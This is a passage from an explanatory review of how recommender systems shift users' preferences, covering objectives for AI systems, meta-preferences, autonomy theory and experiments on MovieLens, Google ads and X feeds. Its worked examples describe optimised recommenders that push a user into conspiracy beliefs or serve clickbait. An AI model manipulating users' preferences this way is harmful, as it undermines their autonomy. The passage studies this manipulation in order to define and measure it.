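| Real-time reward | The user as he is at that step | Converts the conspiracy user if it has three steps or more |
| Final reward | The user as he is at the end | Converts him even if it has one step |
| Initial reward | The user as he was at the start | Keeps a believer a believer, if he started as one |
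| Natural shifts reward | The user as he would have been if the system had done nothing | Gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still push him away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user as he is at that step, but the policy must leave his development unchanged | Rules out helpful influence and usually does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user as he is now, for one step only | Serves clickbait, since the disappointment comes later |
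| Privileged reward | One version of the user, picked by the designer | Needs somebody to pick the right one |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version | Often permits only inaction |

Under initial reward, if a system learns a man's reward function after he has become a believer and he later recovers by chance, its best policy is to convert him again. Retraining it on fresh feedback may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same. Scoring by fixed preferences also doesn't guarantee that the system won't change the user's preferences. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then values each step at −10. Natural shifts reward does the same,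 since without the system he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for one version without making another worse off. This is the gambling-videos case in reverse, with action permitted only where nobody objects. In four of five worked examples it chose either inaction or ordinary news over clickbait. In the fifth, it made a man anxious about dehydration so that he would drink more water, and the paper marks this as hard to assess.

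All eight objectives either allow influence the user might well reject or are too cautious to be of much use. This result is weaker than an impossibility theorem, since a ninth objective might do better. The examples are tiny, the numbers are invented, and Carroll and colleagues say that their verdicts on which policies are acceptable are their own normative judgments. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage without any general theory to help friends whose preferences change. But ParetoUD's caution is likely to be a particular problem for recommenders, because inaction is hard to define for a feed.

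### The same numbers with another story

In the conspiracy example, it seems obvious that the natural state should take priority. Carroll and colleagues test this by keeping the mathematics and changing the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She scores a nudge at −100 when she is tired and at 100 when she is energised. When energised, she also wants the trainer to nudge her on days when she is tired and will hate it.

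The states, actions, transitions and scores match those of the conspiracy example exactly. Yet many people who side with the natural user against the believer will side with energised Diana against tired Diana, or at least hesitate. If both intuitions are right, no general formula can respect both, because a formula depends only on these features and so gives the same answer in each case. If a coin toss decided which of the two situations a system faced, it would act wrongly in one of them, whatever objective we gave it in advance.

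The scores are arguably incomplete, since they omit the facts that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. According to the paper, the result does depend partly on such gaps, but probably no one could close them for a system that handles millions of different situations. A recommender's logs might show the same initial reluctance, rising engagement and eventual satisfaction for a user who drifted into weightlifting and one who drifted into a cult. To tell these users apart, we need information that the scores leave out. Two kinds that philosophers have studied are what the user thinks of her own preferences and how she came to have them.

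### Preferences about preferences

Someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't. The wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) sorts the combinations of preference and meta-preference into a grid. Liking something and being content to like it is a "righteous pleasure", and liking it but wishing not to is a "guilty pleasure". Dislikes divide the same way, so a person who hates exercise but wishes she enjoyed it has a "guilty hatred".

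They use this to criticise the methods that define an acceptable shift by a comparison condition. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Random slates might never have given him that taste. If a feed full of recipes did, the recommender would have caused a shift he welcomes, but a penalty on departures from random slates would count it as a fault. In their words, "Causal analysis alone won't cut it": only the user's meta-preferences determine whether an induced shift is welcome, whatever its size.

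People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Many would be happy to learn to love opera from a friend but would object to being hypnotized into loving it, even though the result is the same. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing items likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. If a woman sees that it has inferred she likes musicals from the 1970s and says that she doesn't, it can treat the clicks behind that inference as an anomaly.

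Knowing a user's meta-preference doesn't settle everything. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves football and faintly wishes he read more novels hasn't asked anyone to take football away. Wishing a desire away also doesn't make it someone else's. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) defends an account on which people can recognize that they differ from who they want to be without treating their shortcomings as alien to them, so a guilty pleasure still counts as the person's own.

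The more serious objection, which Ashton and Franklin concede, is that a recommender can shift meta-preferences as well. A recommender that followed meta-preferences could change those first, so that they permitted it to change the user's other preferences. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable. In their example, a fast-food restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. This is plausible for restaurants but less clear for a feed that someone reads for two hours a day for years, and they say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences.

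Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, makes the same objection to theories of autonomy in general. Appealing to higher-order desires can't guarantee that a choice is one's own, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. In the conspiracy example, the believer is probably proud of his new interest and pities the man he was before. His meta-preferences are present preferences too, so we still have to decide whether to consult him before or after the change. Hyun's solution is to require that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation.

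### How the preference came about

The best-known account of preferences with a suspect history is Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016). Elster uses La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and declares them too green. If welfare is getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't reduce his welfare. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his taste is an odd justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive and asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement when the arrangement may have shaped those wants.

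A feed can lead a user to devalue what it doesn't offer. If it never shows him long documentaries, he may decide that they are dull and feel no loss. But the preferences he would have had without the feed can be adapted to what was available in the same way. Someone who grew up in a town without a cinema may have talked himself out of caring about films long before he used a recommender. Removing the recommender therefore removes only one source of adaptation.

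Serene Khader rejects much of Elster's account. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a book about deprivation and development work, she denies that adaptive preferences have to be irrational, unconscious or the result of downgrading what one can't get. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might be persuaded to change after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. She avoids saying that the conditions *caused* the preference because she doesn't want to portray the women she writes about as mere victims of their circumstances.

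Under Khader's definition, a researcher studying a recommender can call a preference adaptive without measuring any shift in it, but needs a view of flourishing, however vague, to do so. The researcher is then judging preferences by something other than preferences. Khader also warns against "psychologizing the structural", which means reading someone's choice among bad options as what she wants all things considered. Researchers could make this mistake with clicks, because a user's click shows how she ranked the items on her slate but doesn't show how she would rank items that were missing from it.

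A review of Khader's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions why we should call a preference adaptive when the problem is the options rather than the preference itself. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) argues that the wider use of adaptive preferences to criticize preference-based accounts of well-being relies on a questionable idea of what a preference is. A user may choose the least bad item on a slate every night and still prefer something the slate never contains. If so, the preference has not adapted, and we were wrong to infer from the choices that it had.

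John Christman offers a test that doesn't depend on whether the preference is good for the person. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) sets out its three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

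Applying this to the guitarist means asking whether he *would* have resisted if he had watched chess take over his evenings, since he probably never noticed it happening. This is a second counterfactual, in addition to what he would prefer without the recommender. The answer may depend on what we imagine telling him. He might have shrugged if told that he was discovering a new game, but he might have closed the app if told that a program had found that chess kept him online for 40 minutes longer. We would also have to decide whether autoplay at one in the morning counts as inhibiting self-reflection.

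Harry Frankfurt thought that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, how he came to have it makes no difference, at least to his moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, replies with a thought experiment about an exceptionally kind woman who has worked for years to become so. Overnight and without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. She may be wholeheartedly behind her new desires, but it is hard to hold her responsible. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the opposite view, that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility.

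This dispute has limited bearing on recommenders because it is about blame. A person could be fully responsible for acting on an implanted desire and still have been wronged by the implanting. Mele's case is also persuasive because the change is fast and complete. His formal condition for excusing someone applies to sudden, radical and recent transformations that the person did not consent to. A year of clips changes a user gradually, and the user's own clicks help to steer the change. This doesn't show that the resulting taste is his own, since Mele's condition is only meant to be sufficient for excusing someone. But most feeds fall somewhere between the overnight reversal and ordinary life, in a range where intuitions are much weaker.

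Mele distinguishes between requiring that a person have a history of the right sort (a positive requirement) and requiring only that she lack a history of the wrong sort (a negative one). He prefers the negative kind, partly because of an imaginary agent, Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of values and no past. A positive requirement would imply that she is not autonomous, even if she could freely drop any value she disliked. Positive requirements are very demanding when applied to tastes. Someone who likes cricket because his father had it on every summer never examined how the taste formed or decided that it was worth keeping. *Autonomy and History* argues that many autonomous desires similarly lack proper origins, deliberate endorsement or both.

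A negative requirement more easily allows a taste for cricket to count as the user's own, but it needs a list of histories that disqualify a preference. Most lists would include hypnosis and deception. It is less clear whether they should include selection by a program that maximises watch time, and the answer may depend on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Some theorists say it does, in which case a platform could avoid the charge of manipulation by publishing how its ranking works. Ashton and Franklin agree with those who say that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works.

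### Preferences that form in the choosing

Every candidate so far assumes that the user already has preferences. Psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, and that their answer depends on how they are asked. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in the 1970s, many people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but then put a higher price on the second. Franklin and colleagues cite related findings that people judge an object differently when comparing it with others than when rating it alone, and that they resolve conflicts between their values differently depending on the situation, who they are with and how the issue is presented.

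The economist Robert Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, doubts that such answers are noisy reports of a true preference that better methods could uncover. They argue that economists who try to "purify" people's choices of error imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in that inner agent. If they are right, the user's endorsement on reflection is the hardest standard to defend, because it was supposed to be what the inner agent would say.

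Even if the inner agent exists, behaviour alone can't reveal it. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one can't learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from watching her, without adding normative assumptions. A woman who watches clips until three in the morning may love them and be acting rationally, or she may want to sleep and be acting irrationally, and her viewing record is consistent with both. Carroll and colleagues similarly expect that a person's "true reward function" would remain inaccessible even if it existed, so designers will have to deal with preferences that at least appear to change.

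This does not make all preferences arbitrary. A man who turns down horror films on every slate, in every survey and at every price has a preference by any useful definition, and if a year with a feed reverses all those answers, something about him has changed. Construction matters most for unfamiliar things, which are much of what recommenders show people. When the guitarist signed up, he may have had no view on live chess, and his first answer might have depended on whether it was offered next to a guitar lesson or a tax seminar. In that case, the feed helped form a new preference about chess rather than overwriting an old one, and his earlier self could object only to the loss of the guitar.

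## Measuring a preference rather than a click

When the guitarist takes up live chess, the platform records what he clicked but not what he likes. To infer preferences from clicks, a researcher has to assume something about how people choose, and the same clicks can imply different preferences under different assumptions.

### From clicks to values

The usual assumption is the logit choice model. Each item $i$ has a value $v_i$ to the user, and the probability that she picks it from the slate $s$ is

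$$P(i \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_{j \in s} e^{\beta v_j}},$$

so it is proportional to $e^{\beta v_i}$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she values most. If $\beta$ is 0 she picks at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes the best item. With two items, the formula reduces to

$$\ln \frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \beta\,(v_1 - v_2).$$

We can therefore use a click rate to infer only the gap between two values, multiplied by $\beta$. We can't distinguish a user who comes to like jazz more from one who comes to like football less. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ also leaves the click rates unchanged.

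Suppose a slate contains a jazz clip and a football clip. At sign-up, a user picks jazz 25% of the time, and a year later 50% of the time. In this invented example, four different changes could each explain the increase:

| What changed | Value of jazz | Value of football | $\beta$ | Chance that she looks only at the top item | Chance of picking jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (sign-up) | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
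| Her taste for jazz | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The slate, which now has a duller match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Her attention, with jazz now on top | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Her care in choosing | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the attention row, she clicks the top item without looking further a third of the time and otherwise chooses as she did at sign-up, which gives $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.25 = 0.50$.

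A fixed test slate, like the one in the outrage example, rules out the duller match as an explanation. Fixing the order of the items also rules out the platform having moved jazz to the top. But a year with the feed may have taught her to take whatever comes first. Further slates can help detect carelessness. If she has stopped caring what she clicks, her choices between football and cookery should also have moved towards 50:50, whereas a new taste for jazz alone would leave them unchanged. These slates still can't distinguish a careless user from one who has come to like everything equally.

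### Why more clicks don't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the result mentioned earlier, that behaviour alone can't reveal both preferences and rationality. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and has to work out both parts. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely.

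A user who picks jazz every evening may be a perfectly rational jazz lover. She may instead hate jazz and be perfectly anti-rational, always doing what she values least. Or she may value nothing and click from habit. Watching her longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would favour the last two, silly as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and the silly ones are barely longer than that. A realistic account of someone's tastes and biases takes more code. Reversing both the tastes and the planner adds hardly any code, so a realistic explanation always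 has an opposite of about the same length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

People often agree when they judge one another's preferences. The paper takes this as a sign that they share "normative assumptions", assumptions about preferences or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

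Measuring an induced shift requires fewer assumptions than measuring a preference. If we assume that people are more likely to pick what they value more, and that the recommender has not changed how they choose, then people picking jazz more often from the same slate means that they have come to value it more relative to the other items. We don't need to know how rational they are. The second assumption is more doubtful, because autoplay and endless scrolling may well change how people choose. An error in the choice rule also carries over into any simulation that uses it.

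### Impulsive and considered choices

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) make one such normative assumption explicit. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, he might have been glad of a refill.

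The paper's model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. If it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2, which is forward-looking, decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how system 1 will behave once the app is open. The paper treats system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones.

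To see what this implies for session length, suppose system 2 wants five items on average. Each wanted item is worth 2, each item after that is worth 0, and the time spent on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. If $p$ is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, the user watches $p/(1-p)$ unwanted items on average before she leaves.

| $p$ | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to system 2 |
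|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 if she opened the app | −4, so she stays away |

As $p$ rises, sessions get longer while she gets less out of them, until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going cold turkey, and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. A platform could also reach nine items by finding better content, so that system 2 wanted all nine. The session would then be worth 9 instead of 1, but the engagement figures would look the same.

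This matters for measuring shifts because a recommender can raise $p$ just by choosing different items, without changing the user. The model is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how common this is, and its authors warn against assuming that all online content is addictive. They suggest that platforms supplement behavioural data with other data, even in small amounts, to find out which content resembles chips. Treating system 2 as the real user is also open to the same objections as judging by what someone would endorse on reflection.

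### Did she always like jazz?

A user who has never heard jazz comes across a track in her feed, loves it and plays jazz every day from then on. Her clicks have changed, but perhaps she would have loved jazz at any time in the past ten years if someone had played it to her. In that case, the recommender gave her information without changing her taste.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into a model of choice. Each film has a quality specific to each user, which she learns only by watching it. Until then, she chooses based on the quality she expects and how unsure she is. A recommendation can bring a film to her attention (exposure) or give her evidence of how much she would like it (information). Either can change what she watches without changing her taste, which the model treats as unaffected by recommendations.

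They tested the model on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. The main analysis covers 1,006 users over six months in 2021. For each user, the team grouped the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into threes with nearly equal predictions. They randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. Only films in the recommendation set could appear among the site's "top picks". In regular surveys, users saw posters of films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets and reported what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were, so the surveys exposed users to films without recommending them.

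Among the films that the experiment actually showed to users and the films grouped with them, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation added a further 1.8 points, though the paper's introduction gives 1.8 points as the increase over the control group. Being reminded that a film exists accounts for only a small part of a recommendation's effect.

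The evidence on beliefs is weaker. On average, a recommendation did not make users surer about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It had a small effect on users who had been very unsure beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect on uncertainty was 0.034 lower for the least sure users than for the surest. The study may understate the effect, because the belief surveys excluded films a user had already watched, and a recommendation that changed a user's mind would often have led her to watch the film. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user would visit a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone had no effect.

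All the participants had already rated more than 100 films, so they probably had less to learn than most people. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), again finds that information has a stronger influence than exposure, particularly among less experienced users.

Aridor and colleagues also found evidence that watching one film makes people surer what similar films will be like, and that people watch more when they are surer. Someone who sees one Korean thriller could go on to watch ten because she now knows what to expect. In a log this looks like a growing taste, or even like the drift towards extremes in the simulations described earlier. But the team assumed in their model that tastes stay fixed, and they didn't test whether six months of recommendations had changed what people enjoyed.

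In principle, we can separate taste from information by giving everyone the same information. We could play the same jazz track in full to people who have and haven't used the recommender, and ask how much they liked it. If the ratings match, the earlier difference in clicks came from what the recommender's users knew. This works less well for acquired tastes. Twenty hours of listening may teach someone that she likes jazz or may *make* her like it, and her rating afterwards would be the same either way.

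Whether information counts as part of the induced shift depends on what the researcher wants to know. Recommenders exist largely to help people find what they already like. In a large online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025, *Beyond the Stars*) found that plain ratings made consumers better off when they all agreed on which product was better, but not when their tastes differed. Algorithmic recommendations and filtered ratings did help when tastes differed. But a feed can also steer people by what it leaves out. If a user learns from it only about things that will keep her watching, it can change her life a good deal without changing her taste.

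### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Because clicks mix so many things together, a site might instead ask people to rate what they have seen. One problem is that many sites display a predicted rating next to the item, which can influence the rating a user gives. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, studied how this display and the rating scale affect people's opinions. In the first of three experiments described in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users re-rated films. Users were fairly consistent across different rating scales, but Cosley and colleagues found that they tended to rate towards whatever prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Users could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, told the press that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but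 loses trust in the long term.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three controlled laboratory experiments, two of them using television programmes, on how seeing a predicted rating affects the rating a user gives. It describes the effect as a form of anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a follow-up by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, compared ways of displaying the prediction. Graphical displays biased people's ratings less than numbers did, but none of the designs removed the bias. The bias arose partly because predictions and ratings used compatible scales, so a prediction of four stars easily became a rating of four stars.

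This could distort a measured shift. Suppose two groups of users would both rate a jazz album 3.5 without seeing a prediction. The recommender's users see a prediction of 4.5 beside the album, and the comparison group sees no number. If people move their ratings a third of the way towards the prediction (an invented fraction), the first group rates the album 3.83. A researcher would report a shift of 0.33 although both groups like the album equally. If the recommender trains on these ratings, they would also make its prediction seem more accurate than it was.

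The obvious remedy is to hide the prediction when asking for the rating. This doesn't undo any influence of earlier predictions, but in a study of induced shifts that influence may be part of what we want to measure. If someone still rates the album higher a month later with no number on the screen, seeing the prediction may have changed her opinion of the album as well as the rating she gave at the time.

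### Giving both groups the same test

We can remove many of these differences by exposing two groups to different things for a while, then showing both the same items and comparing their responses. In the model case, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads Google showed alongside its search results changed how willing people were to click on later ads. They call a fall in this willingness ads blindness and a rise ads sightedness.

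An ordinary A/B test, which gives one group the current system A and another group a new version B, can't easily measure what users learn. If B shows more ads, the number of ads people click will change on the first day, before they have learned anything. This immediate effect is usually much larger than the learned one, and it varies with the season and other changes to the site. The team found it basically impossible to correct for these variations with a model.

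So they added a post-period. After group B had spent, typically, about three months with the new version, both groups received identical treatment. Any difference that remained had to come from what they had seen before. In symbols, with $s^*$ for the common test,

$$D = P(\text{click} \mid s^*, \text{history } B) - P(\text{click} \mid s^*, \text{history } A).$$

They also ran a pre-period with identical treatment, to check that the groups were alike at the start.

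A post-period can measure learning only after the treatment ends. To track the learning as it happened, the team also showed B to a second group, drawn afresh each day from a large pool of people who otherwise saw A. On any given day, both groups saw B and differed only in what they were used to. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

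*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) traces these changes to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. LinkedIn faced a similar trade-off between engagement and advertising revenue in its feed. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changes over time with different amounts of advertising.

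The Google studies grouped cookies, small files that identify a browser, so someone who deletes her cookies drops out. Hohnhold and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because there is no reason why ad quality should predict which cookies survive. They measured learning only for whole groups, so the method doesn't show how much any one person changed. It also doesn't show how people would respond to ads if they had never seen any, because the comparison condition was Google's existing system.

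Even a clean common test doesn't show what people learned. Someone who has clicked on many poor ads may believe the next one will be poor too, or may have got into the habit of ignoring that part of the page. Ad quality drives the effect, which suggests that beliefs play a part. Either explanation could hold without any change in which products people want.

With a recommender, giving both groups the same *policy* in the post-period would still show them different items, so the test needs fixed slates. The items must be new to everyone in both groups, and the test should be short because people start to adapt to what they see during it. It can only detect shifts in the tastes it covers, so a slate of cookery videos cannot detect a change in someone's taste for jazz.

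### Surveys, ratings and choices

A researcher who runs a common test still has to decide what to record.

| Outcome | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choices from a fixed slate | Actual behaviour | Mixes taste with information, attention and impulse |
| Expected rating before watching | The user's beliefs | Asking about an item also draws attention to it |
| Rating after watching | Reported enjoyment | Moves towards any prediction on display |
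| Survey questions about regret or meta-preferences | Considered judgments | Costs nothing to answer carelessly |
| Paid choices to leave a platform | Answers with money at stake | Values the whole platform, not a taste |

Surveys can also cover attitudes that no slate would show, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. But only people who agree to take part answer them. Of the 4,572 users whom MovieLens targeted, 1,452 enrolled and 1,033 completed at least one survey about their beliefs. Such data would still be useful to most platforms, which have records of what users did but few records of what they expected. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) publishes data of this kind and a procedure for collecting them that other platforms could adopt.

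What people say they want (their stated preferences) often conflicts with what their choices suggest (their revealed preferences). Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had been choosing to use social media every day appeared no less happy, and in some cases happier, after they stopped. Impulse could explain this, but so could the collective trap that kept students on TikTok in Bursztyn and colleagues' study. A student in that trap may be choosing carefully. If we attributed the gap between her words and her behaviour to weak self-control, we would misread her preferences, and a screen-time limit would do little for her.

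Recording several outcomes in one test helps distinguish such explanations. Suppose one group spends a year with the recommender and another with a chronological feed, and both then get the same ten unfamiliar jazz tracks. We ask what rating they expect to give each track, then let them choose some to play. Finally, we play all ten in full and ask for ratings without showing the recommender's predictions. If the groups expect different ratings but give similar ones after listening, the recommender has probably changed what people know about jazz. If they differ only in what they choose to play, attention or impulse is a more likely explanation. A difference in ratings after listening is the best evidence of a changed taste, although a year of seeing predicted ratings may also have changed what people mean by four stars.

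## Switching the recommender on or off in experiments

Random assignment makes two groups of users alike at the start of the study, but it can't remove the effects of what they saw before it, and most participants have already used the recommender for years.

### Five designs

| Design | Feed before the study | Feeds compared during the study | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the recommender from new users | None | Recommender or alternative, from the first day | The whole induced shift since sign-up |
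| Switch existing users off | Recommender | Recommender or alternative | The part of the shift that disappears during the study |
| Switch users on | Alternative | Alternative or recommender | The shift from the first weeks of exposure |
| Re-rank part of a feed | Recommender | Ordinary or altered recommender | The effect of one feature of the ranking |
| Leave the platform | Whole platform | Platform or whatever people do instead | The part of the platform's effect that disappears during the study |

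Withholding the recommender from some new users comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by an induced shift. The platform randomly assigns each person at signup to the recommender or an alternative, such as a chronological feed, and keeps them there. The later difference in preferences between the groups is the average shift since signup, relative to that alternative. But measuring a year's shift takes a year, and outsiders can't run the test because they don't control what new accounts see. People may also quit the duller feed, and then the users who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable.

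Most published experiments start with existing users instead. To see what these estimate, let $Y(h,f)$ be the outcome at the end of the study, such as a political attitude or the chance of picking an outrage clip. Here $h$ is 1 if the user had the recommender before the study and 0 if she had the alternative, and $f$ says the same about the feed during the study. For a user who has had the recommender all along, the whole shift is

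$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\big] + \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big].$$

An experiment that switches the recommender off estimates only the first bracket, the part that goes away with the switch. The second bracket is carry-over, the effect of past exposure that remains afterward.

In the outrage example, the user's chance of picking the clip was 0.45 after a year with the recommender and would have been 0.38 after a year with a chronological feed. If a researcher now moves her to a chronological feed for seven weeks and the chance falls to 0.44, when it would otherwise have stayed at 0.45, the measured effect would be 0.01. The recommender's full effect is 0.07, assuming the 0.38 would not have changed in those weeks either, so the experiment would miss six sevenths of it.

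Switching the recommender on estimates $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$, the effect of some weeks of exposure on people who had been using the alternative. Experiments that switch it on and those that switch it off both use a chronological feed as the comparison condition, and differ only in their users' histories.

### The X experiment

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, discussed earlier for its measures of political attitudes, used both designs at once. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so researchers could pay people to use one or the other without X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited members of its US panel who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second, on average seven weeks later.

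At the start, 76% of participants used the default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either feed with equal probability, regardless of which they had used before. They estimated the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing people who switched from the chronological feed with those who stayed on it. They estimated the effect of switching it off by making the same comparison among people who began on the algorithmic feed.

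The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a shift in a conservative or pro-Kremlin direction.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
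| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched the recommender on, 25.2% said the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it on were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

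Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant political effects, and a shortage of participants can't explain the contrast with switching it on. The estimates for switching off are more precise, because 3,759 people began on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. For the combined index, the reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for switching off. If seven weeks without the algorithm had reversed the effect of seven weeks with it, the estimate should have been near −0.12.

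Philine Widmer, a member of the team, told PsyPost (2026) that they had expected the algorithm to have some effect on attitudes, but not one that ran so clearly in one direction. Because they explained the asymmetry only after finding it, their explanation needs separate evidence.

Partisanship and affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, didn't change either way. According to the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, opinions about current issues may be easier to change than deeper political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but the effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged.

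All these numbers are intention-to-treat estimates, which means they compare people by the feed the team told them to use, whether or not they used it. Leaving out everyone who strayed would spoil the comparison, since people who put up with an unwanted feed for seven weeks probably differ from those who give up. Keeping them in dilutes the effect. About 85% of participants said that they had followed the instruction always or most of the time. Among those who ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on the right feed. The standard correction for people who follow instructions is

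$$\text{effect of using the feed} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{P(\text{used it} \mid \text{told to}) - P(\text{used it} \mid \text{told not to})}.$$

If 85% of each group complied and the rest used the other feed throughout, the denominator is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and 0.12 becomes about 0.17. Gauthier and colleagues estimated this correction directly and report results very similar to the uncorrected ones.

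### Following lists as carry-over

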